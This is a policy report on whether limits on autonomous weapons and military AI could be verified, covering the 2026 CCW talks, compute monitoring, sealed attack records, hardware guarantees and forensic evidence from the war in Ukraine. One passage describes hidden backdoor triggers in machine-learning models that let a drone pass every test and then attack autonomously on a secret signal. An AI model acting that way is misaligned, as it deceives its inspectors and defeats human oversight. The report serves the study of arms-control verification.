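The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, A News reported. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

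Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that by September, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, supported moving to negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno, retelling a Newsweek report, gives three American reasons, none of which concerns verification: that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, that states can update non-binding rules faster, and that autonomous functions can make attacks less dangerous to civilians.

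### What the expert text leaves to each state

The new group can start from a non-binding text that the previous one adopted on 5 September. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had no clause on verification and provided for no declarations, no inspections and no body to receive reports. It said that states should review new autonomous weapons against international law, test them, and review them again after any change that significantly affected how they choose or attack targets. States could voluntarily tell one another how they carried out these reviews, subject to military and commercial secrecy. If an attack might have broken the law, the state that made it had to investigate through its own "internal mechanisms". This was weaker than the self-reporting in the landmine convention, because no state had to send its results to anyone.

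In the final week, the chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that states could not use lawfully, according to a transcript of 3 September in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations thought the wording was too much like a treaty's, and he expected the matter to return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Human Rights Watch adds that the adopted version does not mention design and development either. Inspectors of other weapons usually visit factories and stockpiles, so if states later add inspectors to a text that mainly governs use, the inspectors will have little to inspect.

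References to "traceability" also disappeared. A British delegate had explained the term as the ability to reconstruct how an AI system was built and how it reached a particular output. According to a United Nations transcript, Utrecht University, an observer, had proposed on 2 September that states keep operational logs good enough to review what a weapon had done. Logs that only their owner could read would not amount to verification, but an investigator would have little evidence to request without them.

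According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text still says compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Neither that account nor the chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions any way for one state to check another.

The main governments have not asked for inspections of military AI. Britain said that voluntary exchanges about legal reviews could build international confidence. Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the text should require a state to share source code or training data, two of the things an inspector would most want.

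The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which pressed for binding rules, did not propose inspectors either. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep the requirements on testing and traceability, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Inspection was probably left out because all sides treat the subject as humanitarian law, which regulates how armies fight and relies on each state to discipline its own forces.

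On 4 September the chair recorded that the definition in the text depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on purpose, which an inspector cannot see. Capability is easier to test, but new software can make nearly any drone with a camera and a decent processor capable of autonomous attack, so the result can change from one day to the next.

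The chair also implied that the definition covers a weapon that searches for any member of a class of targets, but not one sent to attack a particular formation that personnel have picked out. To tell whether a weapon is covered, an inspector might therefore have to know what orders were given for its use as well as how it works.

### Four possible limits compared

States could limit military AI at several points, from the vehicle to the data centre where a model is trained.

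| Limit | What others could see | What a state could hide | Time needed for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles | Large aircraft and ships, their bases and factories | Small drones, stored apart from explosives | Minutes to arm a small drone, years to build a large fleet |
| Ban on autonomous attack functions | The drone, its sensors and its processor | The software it will use in war | Hours |
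| Rule that a human must decide each attack | The attack and its effects | Who or what chose the target | Seconds |
| Limits on training or running powerful models | Large data centres, chips and power use | Small models, copied models and the purpose of the work | Weeks to train a large model, minutes to copy one |

### Banning the vehicle

If a treaty banned every armed vehicle without a crew, inspectors would not need to examine any software. The larger vehicles are easy to find. An American MQ-9 Reaper drone has a wingspan of about 20 metres and flies from a runway, so satellites can count such aircraft much as they count bombers. A state would need years to build a large secret fleet, and would also have to train personnel and prepare bases. Nitze relied on the same signs for missiles.

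A soldier can fix a grenade to a small civilian quadcopter in minutes, and until then a state can legally keep any number of both. Counting the drones would mean inspecting the whole civilian drone industry, and Vaynman and Volpe place drones among the technologies that are hardest to limit.

A ban on armed drones would face bigger obstacles than verification. Unlike blinding lasers, armed drones are already in wide use, and Ukraine alone now builds millions of drones. The ban would also cover remotely operated drones, which the CCW talks have never tried to outlaw. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* says that it does not aim to ban even all autonomous weapons.

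A ceiling on the number of large armed drones a state has, checked through serial numbers and short-notice inspections like those under New START, looks feasible. It would not regulate whether a human controlled the drones.

### Banning the software

A ban on autonomous attack functions would address people's concerns more directly, but it would be much harder to verify. The same camera can show a target to a human operator or supply images to a program that selects targets itself, so an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it complies with the ban.

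If the host also let inspectors examine the software, they could record its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. That would show what was on those drones that day, but the host could load a different program the next morning.

If inspectors check the whole fleet every 30 days, and analysis and a response take another 10, inspections give timely warning only of violations that take more than 40 days to become useful. A software update to thousands of drones may take a few hours. No realistic schedule of visits would give timely warning of such an update, and opening more drones at each visit would not help, because the drones can comply during the inspection and be updated afterwards.

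Software tests can also miss hidden behavior. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that whoever trains an image classifier can hide a trigger in it that changes its answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an inspector who can only feed it inputs and watch the outputs cannot find the trigger in any practical amount of time. A drone could therefore wait for a human order to attack in every test, but attack without one in war after receiving a secret signal.

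Watching for tests instead, as each side did with missiles, would reveal less about autonomous drones. A missile test is visible from far away, but a drone that steers itself into a target on a test range looks like one flown by a skilled pilot, and much of the development can take place in simulation. Radio silence is one clue that a drone is steering itself, since a remotely operated drone normally needs a radio link to its operator. But both sides in the war in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which emit no control signal even though a human is steering.

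Defectors, captured drones and intercepted messages could still expose a large programme. A state that planned to use the function widely would have to tell many programmers and soldiers about it. A state that keeps the software ready but installs it only when war starts is unlikely to be exposed beforehand.

### Requiring a human decision

Under a rule on conduct, a state could own any drone and run any software, as long as a human decided each attack. Changing the software would therefore not in itself break the rule, but inspectors would have almost nothing to check in peacetime.

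The evidence has to come from the attack itself, which shows little about how the decision to attack was made. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a remotely operated one. In Dai's terms, the victims know they were attacked but cannot tell whether the attacker broke this rule.

Reports from Ukraine show how hard it can be to tell whether a human controlled a particular strike. WGCU wrote in November 2026 that humans were still remotely controlling the AI-assisted weapons used there. The same month, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (Common Dreams), citing The New York Times, reported that Russia was deploying drones that could strike without a human making the final decision. It said one had hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July, killing three civilians. Even if that drone could choose its own target, the damage does not show whether it did. *Why is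 the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in an individual attack.

The ICRC's proposed limits on targets would help somewhat. If autonomous weapons could lawfully attack only targets such as tanks and radars, an autonomous weapon's strike on a bus would likely be a violation, though somebody would still have to show that the weapon was autonomous.

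Suppose that other states can prove who or what made the decision in only 2 per cent of attacks, and that each attack is an independent chance of exposure. A state that breaks the rule once will almost certainly escape exposure. If it does so 100 times, the chance of at least one exposure is about 87 per cent. Other states could therefore detect routine violations of a rule on conduct, though long after the first violation and perhaps after the war. Most of the possible improvement would come from raising that 2 per cent, for instance by making weapons record the human decision in a form that others can check later.

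States would also have to agree on what counts as a decision. A person who approves 100 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation has formally decided each attack. Türkiye said in September that the references to control should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia would leave the whole question to each government. An inspector could not settle a dispute over the rule itself, even with a complete record of the operators' actions.

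### Limiting the computing

The fourth limit is on computing. An agreement could cap the amount used to train a model, or restrict what large clusters of chips may run. Developers train the most powerful AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A handful of companies design and make the chips.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a good chip of 2023 achieved in training. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the cap in roughly 29 days, and one of 10,000 chips in roughly 290 days. Newer chips would take less time. Inspectors visiting every six months would catch the smaller cluster in time, but the larger one could reach the cap between visits. The biggest sites therefore need some form of continuous monitoring as well as visits.

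Two reports from 2025 set out how that might work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, covers ways countries could check one another's claims about developing and deploying AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, deals with work that uses thousands of high-end chips. This is the same Baker who drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification.

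The verifiers, who could work for the other party or an international body, first have to locate the chips, using manufacturers' records, declarations, satellite pictures and visits. They then have to find out what the chips are doing.

Verifiers can do the second job by repeating part of the training. As training proceeds, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals and gives the verifiers a hash of each, which commits it to those copies without revealing them. Later the verifiers choose some intervals at random. On a computer that both sides trust, they rerun the declared training from one saved copy and check whether it produces the next. If the developer has lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, about 45 random checks give a 90 per cent chance of catching it, as with the sealed containers. These checks cover only the work that the developer declared, so the verifiers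 also need to know that the chips had no spare time for other work.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as taps that record the traffic between them and sensors that measure their power use. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. If they were fully independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance.

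Neither report presents this as a working system. Scher and Thiergart say that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, although more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse. Norway and the United Kingdom had trouble building even one warhead detector that both sides could trust, and an AI cluster is far more complicated than a gamma-ray detector. The extra physical access that Scher and Thiergart suggest also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

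In military AI, verifiers may establish how much computing a model used without learning what it is for. The same model on the same chips can plan deliveries for a supermarket or strikes for an air force. Inspectors in biology also had to determine purpose, and they failed.

The other gap is that a cap on large training runs would miss small models. Suppose a drone needs an image-recognition model that takes 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the cap. A single chip in an office can do that in about three days, and the finished model fits on a memory card. The cap would constrain models that plan campaigns, search intelligence or design new weapons, but it would barely affect drones that select their own targets, which are the weapons the CCW is discussing.

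### Chips, plutonium and germs

The IAEA can account for plutonium because nobody can copy it. The same is true of chips, which come from a few very complex factories. A state that diverts 10,000 chips has 10,000 fewer to show an inspector. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid.

Chips are much more common, though, and nearly all of them have civilian uses. If a country had a million chips and its records were wrong by 1 per cent, 10,000 would be missing, which is enough to break the cap in 290 days in the example above. Chips also fail, and owners scrap and resell them, so the records would never exactly match the actual count. An inspectorate for chips would have to decide, as the IAEA did, how many missing items matter and how soon it must detect a loss.

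A trained model is like a germ in that one hidden copy is enough to make any number of others. But a biological weapons programme also needs bulk supplies, such as the growth medium that exposed Iraq's, and drone software does not. The drones themselves are bulky but legal, so finding them would not by itself show a violation.

The comparison supports limits on chips, large aircraft and perhaps launchers for big swarms, because a state cannot copy them. Such limits would constrain states less than counting nuclear material does, because a state can make an autonomous weapon without a large data centre or a large aircraft but cannot make a nuclear weapon without nuclear material.

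### The claim that AI weapons are unverifiable

In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons. Congress had set up the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report, the commission judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was technically unverifiable at the time. One of its other reasons was that it doubted Russia and China would comply with a ban.

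The judgement was sound for the software on a drone, and it still is. Five years of research have produced better ideas for checking data centres, but no method that stops a state from changing a program after the inspectors leave.

That claim was too broad as a statement about all military AI. Scharre and Lamberth replied in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on every military use of AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on specific uses may be possible. They argue from the history of arms control, in which success depended on how much armies wanted a weapon, how horrible people thought it was, and practical matters such as verification. The ban on blinding lasers supports their argument. The differences between the four limits do too, since other states could count large drones today and might in time be able to monitor large training runs.

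Whether a ban is "unverifiable" also depends on the standard used. By Nitze's standard, it is unverifiable if a state could cheat and gain a significant military advantage before the others could respond. A few hidden drones with illegal software would not give a state that advantage, but switching a whole fleet to such software overnight might. The other side's best protection would be to have its own software ready, which is the arms race the ban was supposed to prevent.

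The commission did not treat its judgement as permanent, and it recommended research into technical means of verifying future agreements on AI weapons. It also wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, although no inspector could have checked whether any of them kept it. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, but each has a strong reason of its own not to let a machine make that decision.

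## Ways to check that a human controlled a weapon

Inspectors cannot confirm that a drone will never attack on its own, because its owner can change the software after they leave. But they might be able to confirm, months later, that a human ordered a particular attack. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) argues that a treaty should still ban autonomous weapons, but that inspectors should verify that an accountable person decided on each use of force, which is easier to check.

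Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out the most detailed plan for checking human control in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the year before the CCW talks began. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours a ban. Altmann (2024) restated the plan with some additions in *Verification Is Possible*.

### Sealed records of each attack

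The plan applies to remotely operated weapons, which the treaty would still allow. It has five steps.

1. **Record.** The control console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Each of them might carry a physical key that holds the code and without which the weapon will not work. The weapon keeps its own record of what it did.
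2. **Seal.** A device attached to the console computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may study its hardware and software. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores the time, with a hash of the weapon's data.
3. **Link.** The console's box sends its hash and time to the weapon's box by radio. If they arrive, the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
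4. **Collect.** Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, copy the hashes and times, and check that the boxes work. Altmann adds that the organisation could download them remotely from a national server.
5. **Check.** Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the full records of certain attacks. It computes their hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

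The state keeps the full records until the organisation asks for them. A spy who broke into the organisation's database could see from the stored times how often each console was used and when. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they say that the spy would learn nothing useful because nobody can rebuild a record from its hash.

Suppose an operator sees a military lorry on the screen at 14:03:05 and orders a drone to fire at 14:03:31.0. The console's box seals the record and stamps it with that time. The drone's box detects the missile launch at 14:03:31.6 and receives the console's hash at 14:03:31.9. Eight months later the organisation asks for the record, and its hash matches the stored one. The order came before the launch, and the video shows that the operator had 26 seconds to look at the lorry.

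The same boxes could also reveal a problem.

| What inspectors find | What may have happened | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The record's hash does not match | Somebody altered the record, perhaps to remove a bus from the picture | A damaged file |
| The drone's box recorded a launch but received nothing from the console | The drone fired without an order | Jamming just after the order |
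| The console's time is 14:03:34, after the launch | Somebody approved the attack once it was under way | The two clocks disagreed |

If the console's message never reached the drone, inspectors would look in the console's own box. A sealed order there stamped 14:03:31.0 would make jamming a plausible explanation for the lost message. If the box held no such order, nobody had used that console to tell the drone to fire.

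Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the records. If 1 per cent of 10,000 recorded attacks broke the rule, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, by the sampling formula given earlier. If only 10 attacks broke the rule, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The chance would also be 26 per cent if 100 attacks broke the rule but inspectors could recognise only one violation in ten from the records.

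Besides random checks, Altmann would let the organisation investigate suspicious attacks, for example if a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

A state can cheat by using drones without glass boxes. Random checks would not detect this, however many records the inspectors opened, just as they would not detect a container hidden outside the declared store.

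Inspectors could also start with a known attack and ask the state for its record. The state could not invent a record afterwards, because the organisation would not hold a matching hash, but it could deny that the drone was its own or say that an artillery shell had caused the damage. Sealing the place of each attack along with the time, which Gubrud mentions as a possibility, would help. If an army made 10,000 drone attacks a day, there would be one about every nine seconds, so the time alone would not identify an attack.

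Gubrud and Altmann also propose that states register every remotely operated weapon with the organisation, that soldiers have a duty to report violations, and that governments use their own intelligence to look for large secret programmes. Altmann adds witnesses and internet searches. The war in Ukraine gives some support to the use of internet searches. According to Slugger O'Toole's *why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026), a commission of inquiry built much of its case about drone attacks there from more than 300 videos and over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram. The attackers had uploaded much of this material themselves to frighten residents. But a state hiding a banned weapon would presumably tell its soldiers not to post anything.

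The scheme also has to work during a war, when states are least willing to admit inspectors. The war in Ukraine kept New START inspections from resuming, even though the United States and Russia were not fighting each other directly. Remote downloads would reduce the need for visits, but a government could stop sending the hashes. The other parties would know this at once, which is more than they would learn without verification. They would not know, however, whether the government had begun to use autonomous weapons.

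### Other ways to defeat the record

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. A state could let software choose the targets and employ people to press the button. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult. The video and the personal keys would make human control harder to fake, but a state might be able to feed the console's recorder a synthetic video before the glass box sealed it.

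Staging thousands of attacks would involve many people, and some might talk. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower protection as checks on AI development, because they can test loosely worded promises that technical methods cannot. Interviews with drone operators could serve the same purpose.

Even a real operator may do little more than approve what the software proposes. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. A sealed record would show how long the operator took to decide, which can't be determined from the damage. But the treaty would have to set a minimum time, and requirements this strict would rule out much of the target-recognition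 software that armies want.

Slugger O'Toole objects instead that keeping a person in the chain restrains very little by itself. Human operators hunted civilians in Ukraine. A complete record of such an attack would show that the state had obeyed the rule on human control but had probably committed a war crime. The government might therefore prefer to withhold all its records and be blamed for breaking the weapons treaty.

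Jamming can also disrupt the glass-box scheme. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on one by Business Insider, describes drones with a "target lock". The operator picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the drone can then finish the attack if the link fails. In that case, the console would hold a genuine order, but the drone's box might never receive its hash. Gubrud and Altmann suggest sending the hash after the order, but sending the two together would solve part of this problem.

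It would not help if the link fails before the operator has picked a target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target by itself if contact is lost. An accurate record of that attack would show that no human made the final choice. The rule would forbid a tactic that armies use because of jamming, and the state would have good reason not to keep the record.

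The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes a different rule, under which commanders would approve a certain level of autonomy for a mapped area and a limited time, instead of a human controlling each attack. It points out that human control of each attack requires a working communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A glass box could seal the map and the commander's approval, and inspectors could check whether later attacks fell inside the boundary. This rule would be easier to verify, but it would allow much of what supporters of a ban want to stop.

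Many attack drones blow up when they hit the target, destroying any glass box on board. Altmann proposes that such a weapon would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute both hashes. This requires a good link just before the attack, but UNIAN notes that a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection. Both hashes would also come from equipment in the same building, so they would no longer provide two separate accounts of the attack.

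Eleven years after the first paper, Altmann wrote that most of the practical work was still undone. Engineers had yet to develop and test the glass boxes and their communications, settle the rules for weapons that destroy themselves, or study systematically how a state might cheat. Altmann suggested simulations first, then joint trials like the warhead exercises of Norway and the United Kingdom. The cryptography is the easiest part, because hash functions are in everyday use and armed forces already record their remote attacks.

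Altmann also thought in 2024 that states could still ban autonomous weapons before they came to depend on them. There is less time for that now, and a treaty would require armies to give up weapons they have already used. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against targets in occupied Crimea, and Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

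### Inspecting only the part that fires

Another approach is to check the weapon before it is used in combat. In *AI Verification*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, Mittelsteadt (2021) started from the objection that no army would show outsiders all of a drone's software, and proposed showing them only the part that could break the rule.

A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and weapons. Inspectors would examine the weapons subsystem, which Mittelsteadt called a verification zone, and trace where its commands came from. The other subsystems could stay secret, and inspectors would assume that they contained AI. The drone would pass if the command to fire could come only from a source that inspectors could see and trace to a human, and it would fail if a secret part could send that command.

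Engineers could make human control easier to check by sending every command through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts orders to fire only from an approved source. The checkpoint might let a navigation system supply the target's coordinates but block it from ordering an attack. Alternatively, engineers could leave out the physical connection between the AI and the weapon.

Inspectors would then take a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash on each visit. Between visits, a device on the drone could compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it. Another sensor could monitor the computer's faint electromagnetic radiation and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. Mittelsteadt cited a study that had detected malicious software this way more than 99 per cent of the time, but warned that the pattern could also be altered by ageing circuits and nearby jamming equipment,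 which would be common on a battlefield.

Mittelsteadt presented these as possibilities for engineers to study, and acknowledged that existing drones were too interconnected to divide up easily. The proposal also has gaps that matter more today. A command that reaches the drone by radio may come from software in the control station, so inspectors would have to examine the station too. A drone that attacks by steering into its target has no separate weapon to isolate. Every legitimate software update changes the hash, so an army that updated its drones weekly would need its new code approved every week.

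Mittelsteadt also suggested a quick first check, opening the drone to look for chips designed to run AI, and cited a forecast that most AI systems would soon use specialised chips. But a remotely operated drone may carry such a chip to help it stay on a target that a human has chosen. Mittelsteadt also noted that small drones might be able to run AI on ordinary processors, so the absence of an AI chip would not prove that a human controlled the drone.

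### Chips that vouch for their own software

An inspector who receives a hash from a drone needs to know that the hash matches the program the drone is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could provide this assurance. A tamper-proof case would hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The second processor would sign statements about what the chip was doing, using a secret key that the case would erase if anybody tried to open the case. Other governments could check the signature without seeing the software.

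The idea is mainly for data centres. Petrie and colleagues introduce its use in drones with the words "More speculatively", and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call it "still quite speculative". They give several reasons:

- Nobody has worked out how to turn a promise such as "a human decides" into a rule that a chip can check without revealing other facts about the weapon.
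- The owner could replace the chip with an unrestricted one when a war began.
- Other states would need to confirm that the chip really controlled the drone, which could mean examining much of the design.

A chip would have difficulty detecting that it was flying a drone, and more difficulty detecting whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. If the chip only reported on its software, the owner could also stop the reports at any time. Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted the reports and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. They would prefer chips that blocked violations of the rule, but the owner could still replace them.

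Baker and colleagues note that developers have released a limited version of the signed certificates, though making chips tamper-proof remains a major technical challenge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats ordinary inspections of data centres as possible today. But it quotes an assessment that the highest level of assurance, which involves short-notice visits, signed reports from the hardware and destructive tests of sample chips, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

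Price also makes it harder to secure the chips in drones. Extra security may add little to the cost of a large data-centre chip, but the small Nvidia computers found in Russian drones start at $249 and are on general sale. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the most powerful chips and accept that their scheme would miss some smaller ones. An army could buy one of those to build an autonomous drone.

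### Evidence from the wreckage

Investigators can sometimes learn how a weapon worked without its owner's help. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that arms control for autonomous weapons should rely more on battlefield evidence, because the traditional focus on production does not suit a weapon defined by its software. Armies lose drones in enormous numbers, and the other side can collect them.

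| Clue | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | Strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end | The drone may have flown a fixed route to a target that a human chose |
| A chip designed for AI | The drone could probably recognise targets | Many remotely operated drones could use one too |
| No such chip | Evidence against autonomous attack | An ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone |
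| Very fast reactions | No human had time to decide | The owner can programme a delay |
| Hundreds of drones acting together | Too many for operators to steer one by one | They may all be following routes set in advance |
| Recovered software and flight logs | What the drone could attack and perhaps what it did | The owner can encrypt or destroy them |

Kallenborn regards a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. Mittelsteadt's point about ordinary processors is a reason for more caution, at least for small drones. For a large swarm, Kallenborn suggests checking whether the drones changed their behaviour in response to events, which a fixed route cannot explain.

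A cheat could defeat that test by programming a delay, but would lose some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. That loss may matter little in Ukraine, where a main reason for autonomy is that jamming cuts the radio link. A drone that waits ten seconds before attacking is still useful if no operator could have reached it.

The clues differ greatly in strength. In an invented example, 90 per cent of autonomous drones and 60 per cent of remotely operated ones have an AI chip, while 50 per cent of autonomous drones and 1 per cent of remotely operated ones have no means of receiving commands. If an investigator initially puts the chance that a drone was autonomous at 5 per cent, finding a chip would raise it to only 7 per cent. Finding no receiver would raise it to 72 per cent, and the two clues together would raise it to about 80 per cent if they were independent. The example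 shows why investigators should look first for an antenna or a fibre-optic cable.

Investigators in Ukraine made a similar check when they examined the drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates the deaths to 6 July 2026. Air defence officers had detected no radio traffic from the group of about half a dozen drones. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the first reason to suspect autonomous guidance was that the recovered drones had Nvidia computers but no communication antennas.

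The software provided much stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images that the drones used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of object they were trained to attack. The investigators concluded that people had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had picked the final aim point, probably a propane tank. The drone hit an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below.

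This is the best public evidence so far that outsiders can establish how an autonomous weapon chose its target, and collecting it required no inspectors or Russian cooperation. But Russia could make the next investigation much harder by encrypting the computer. The evidence also came from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia, so a supervisory body would want to examine the parts for itself. A government could also make the legal argument that humans selected the petrol station and the drone merely chose where to hit it.

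Examining wreckage could partly close the main gap in the glass-box scheme, because it does not depend on the attacker's records. If 1 per cent of an army's drones were autonomous and investigators examined 300 that had come down at random, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 was autonomous. Investigators would still have to recognise it, and drones that explode leave less to examine than those that crash or run out of power. Whoever controls the ground also controls the wreckage, so an attack deep inside the attacker's own territory might leave nothing for anyone else to study.

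### Who would do the checking

Gubrud and Altmann would have a new treaty organisation register weapons, collect the hashes, investigate suspicious attacks and build up its own expertise. Altmann takes the OPCW as the model and considers visits between the parties, like those in Europe under the Vienna Document, less suitable for a worldwide treaty.

This preference makes sense because the records that inspectors request would show how well a drone's cameras see, how its operators work and perhaps how they choose targets. If the parties inspected each other, a rival would get all of this, and waiting a year would not make it harmless. A treaty organisation could limit its reports to whether a human had made the decision, but a host that remembered UNSCOM might not trust its staff to keep the rest secret. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find a body that all the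 major powers trusted to inspect AI, which is partly why they want the chip to do the checking.

The number of drones would be a problem for either kind of inspector. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million. Spending five minutes on each of a million glass boxes would take inspectors about 10,400 eight-hour days. IAEA inspectors spend a little over 14,000 days a year in the field worldwide. A drone organisation would have to check a sample of the boxes and rely on remote downloads for the rest, or install boxes only at the consoles and lose the second record.

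Rivals that are not ready for a treaty could try a smaller version first. Altmann suggests states could voluntarily seal their attack records and leave the hashes with an intermediary they both trust. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then produce its record, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it. This would help an honest state defend itself, but a dishonest one could decline to take part.

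If the parties relied on chips that report on their own software, someone would also have to monitor the factories, since a state could build a secret weakness into the chips. Aarne and Petrie say that an international body could do this, or each major member state, or both. They suggest randomly assigning chips to testing centres and taking some apart. The parties would then check the equipment closely once, and might need fewer visits to one another's bases.

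A third group of possible inspectors would work for the countries that buy weapons. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a policy brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah, *Toward Verifiable Controls on AI-Enabled Weapons in Africa*. Many African governments import drones and have to accept the seller's word about how the software identifies targets and when it does not attack. According to a 2025 study cited in the summary, the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024.

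Gor and Yeboah want buyers to agree on common conditions. A seller would have to declare a weapon's autonomous functions and its limits on targeting, give access to test results, and report incidents and important changes. Regional assessors would examine the weapon under controlled access when it arrived and again after software updates. If the seller's claims proved false, the buyer could suspend or end the contract. The African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which supports the continent's nuclear-weapon-free zone, is a precedent for countries pooling this kind of work.

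This is probably the easiest of the proposals to start, because it needs no global treaty and no consent from a rival. A buyer can demand access as a condition of the sale, and several buyers acting together can demand more than a single buyer can. The assessors would also test weapons regularly, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, has proposed going further, by banning fully autonomous weapons in a charter and licensing imported AI surveillance technology across the continent. Under its proposal, a committee of African intelligence services would enforce the licences, and outsiders might have more trouble checking the committee's findings than those of a public testing centre.

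Testing on behalf of buyers would protect them from sellers' false claims, a narrower aim than verifying a ban. The assessors would know what a drone could do on the day they tested it, but not whether the buying government later let it choose its own targets. They would also have no access to weapons that countries such as Russia and Ukraine make for themselves.
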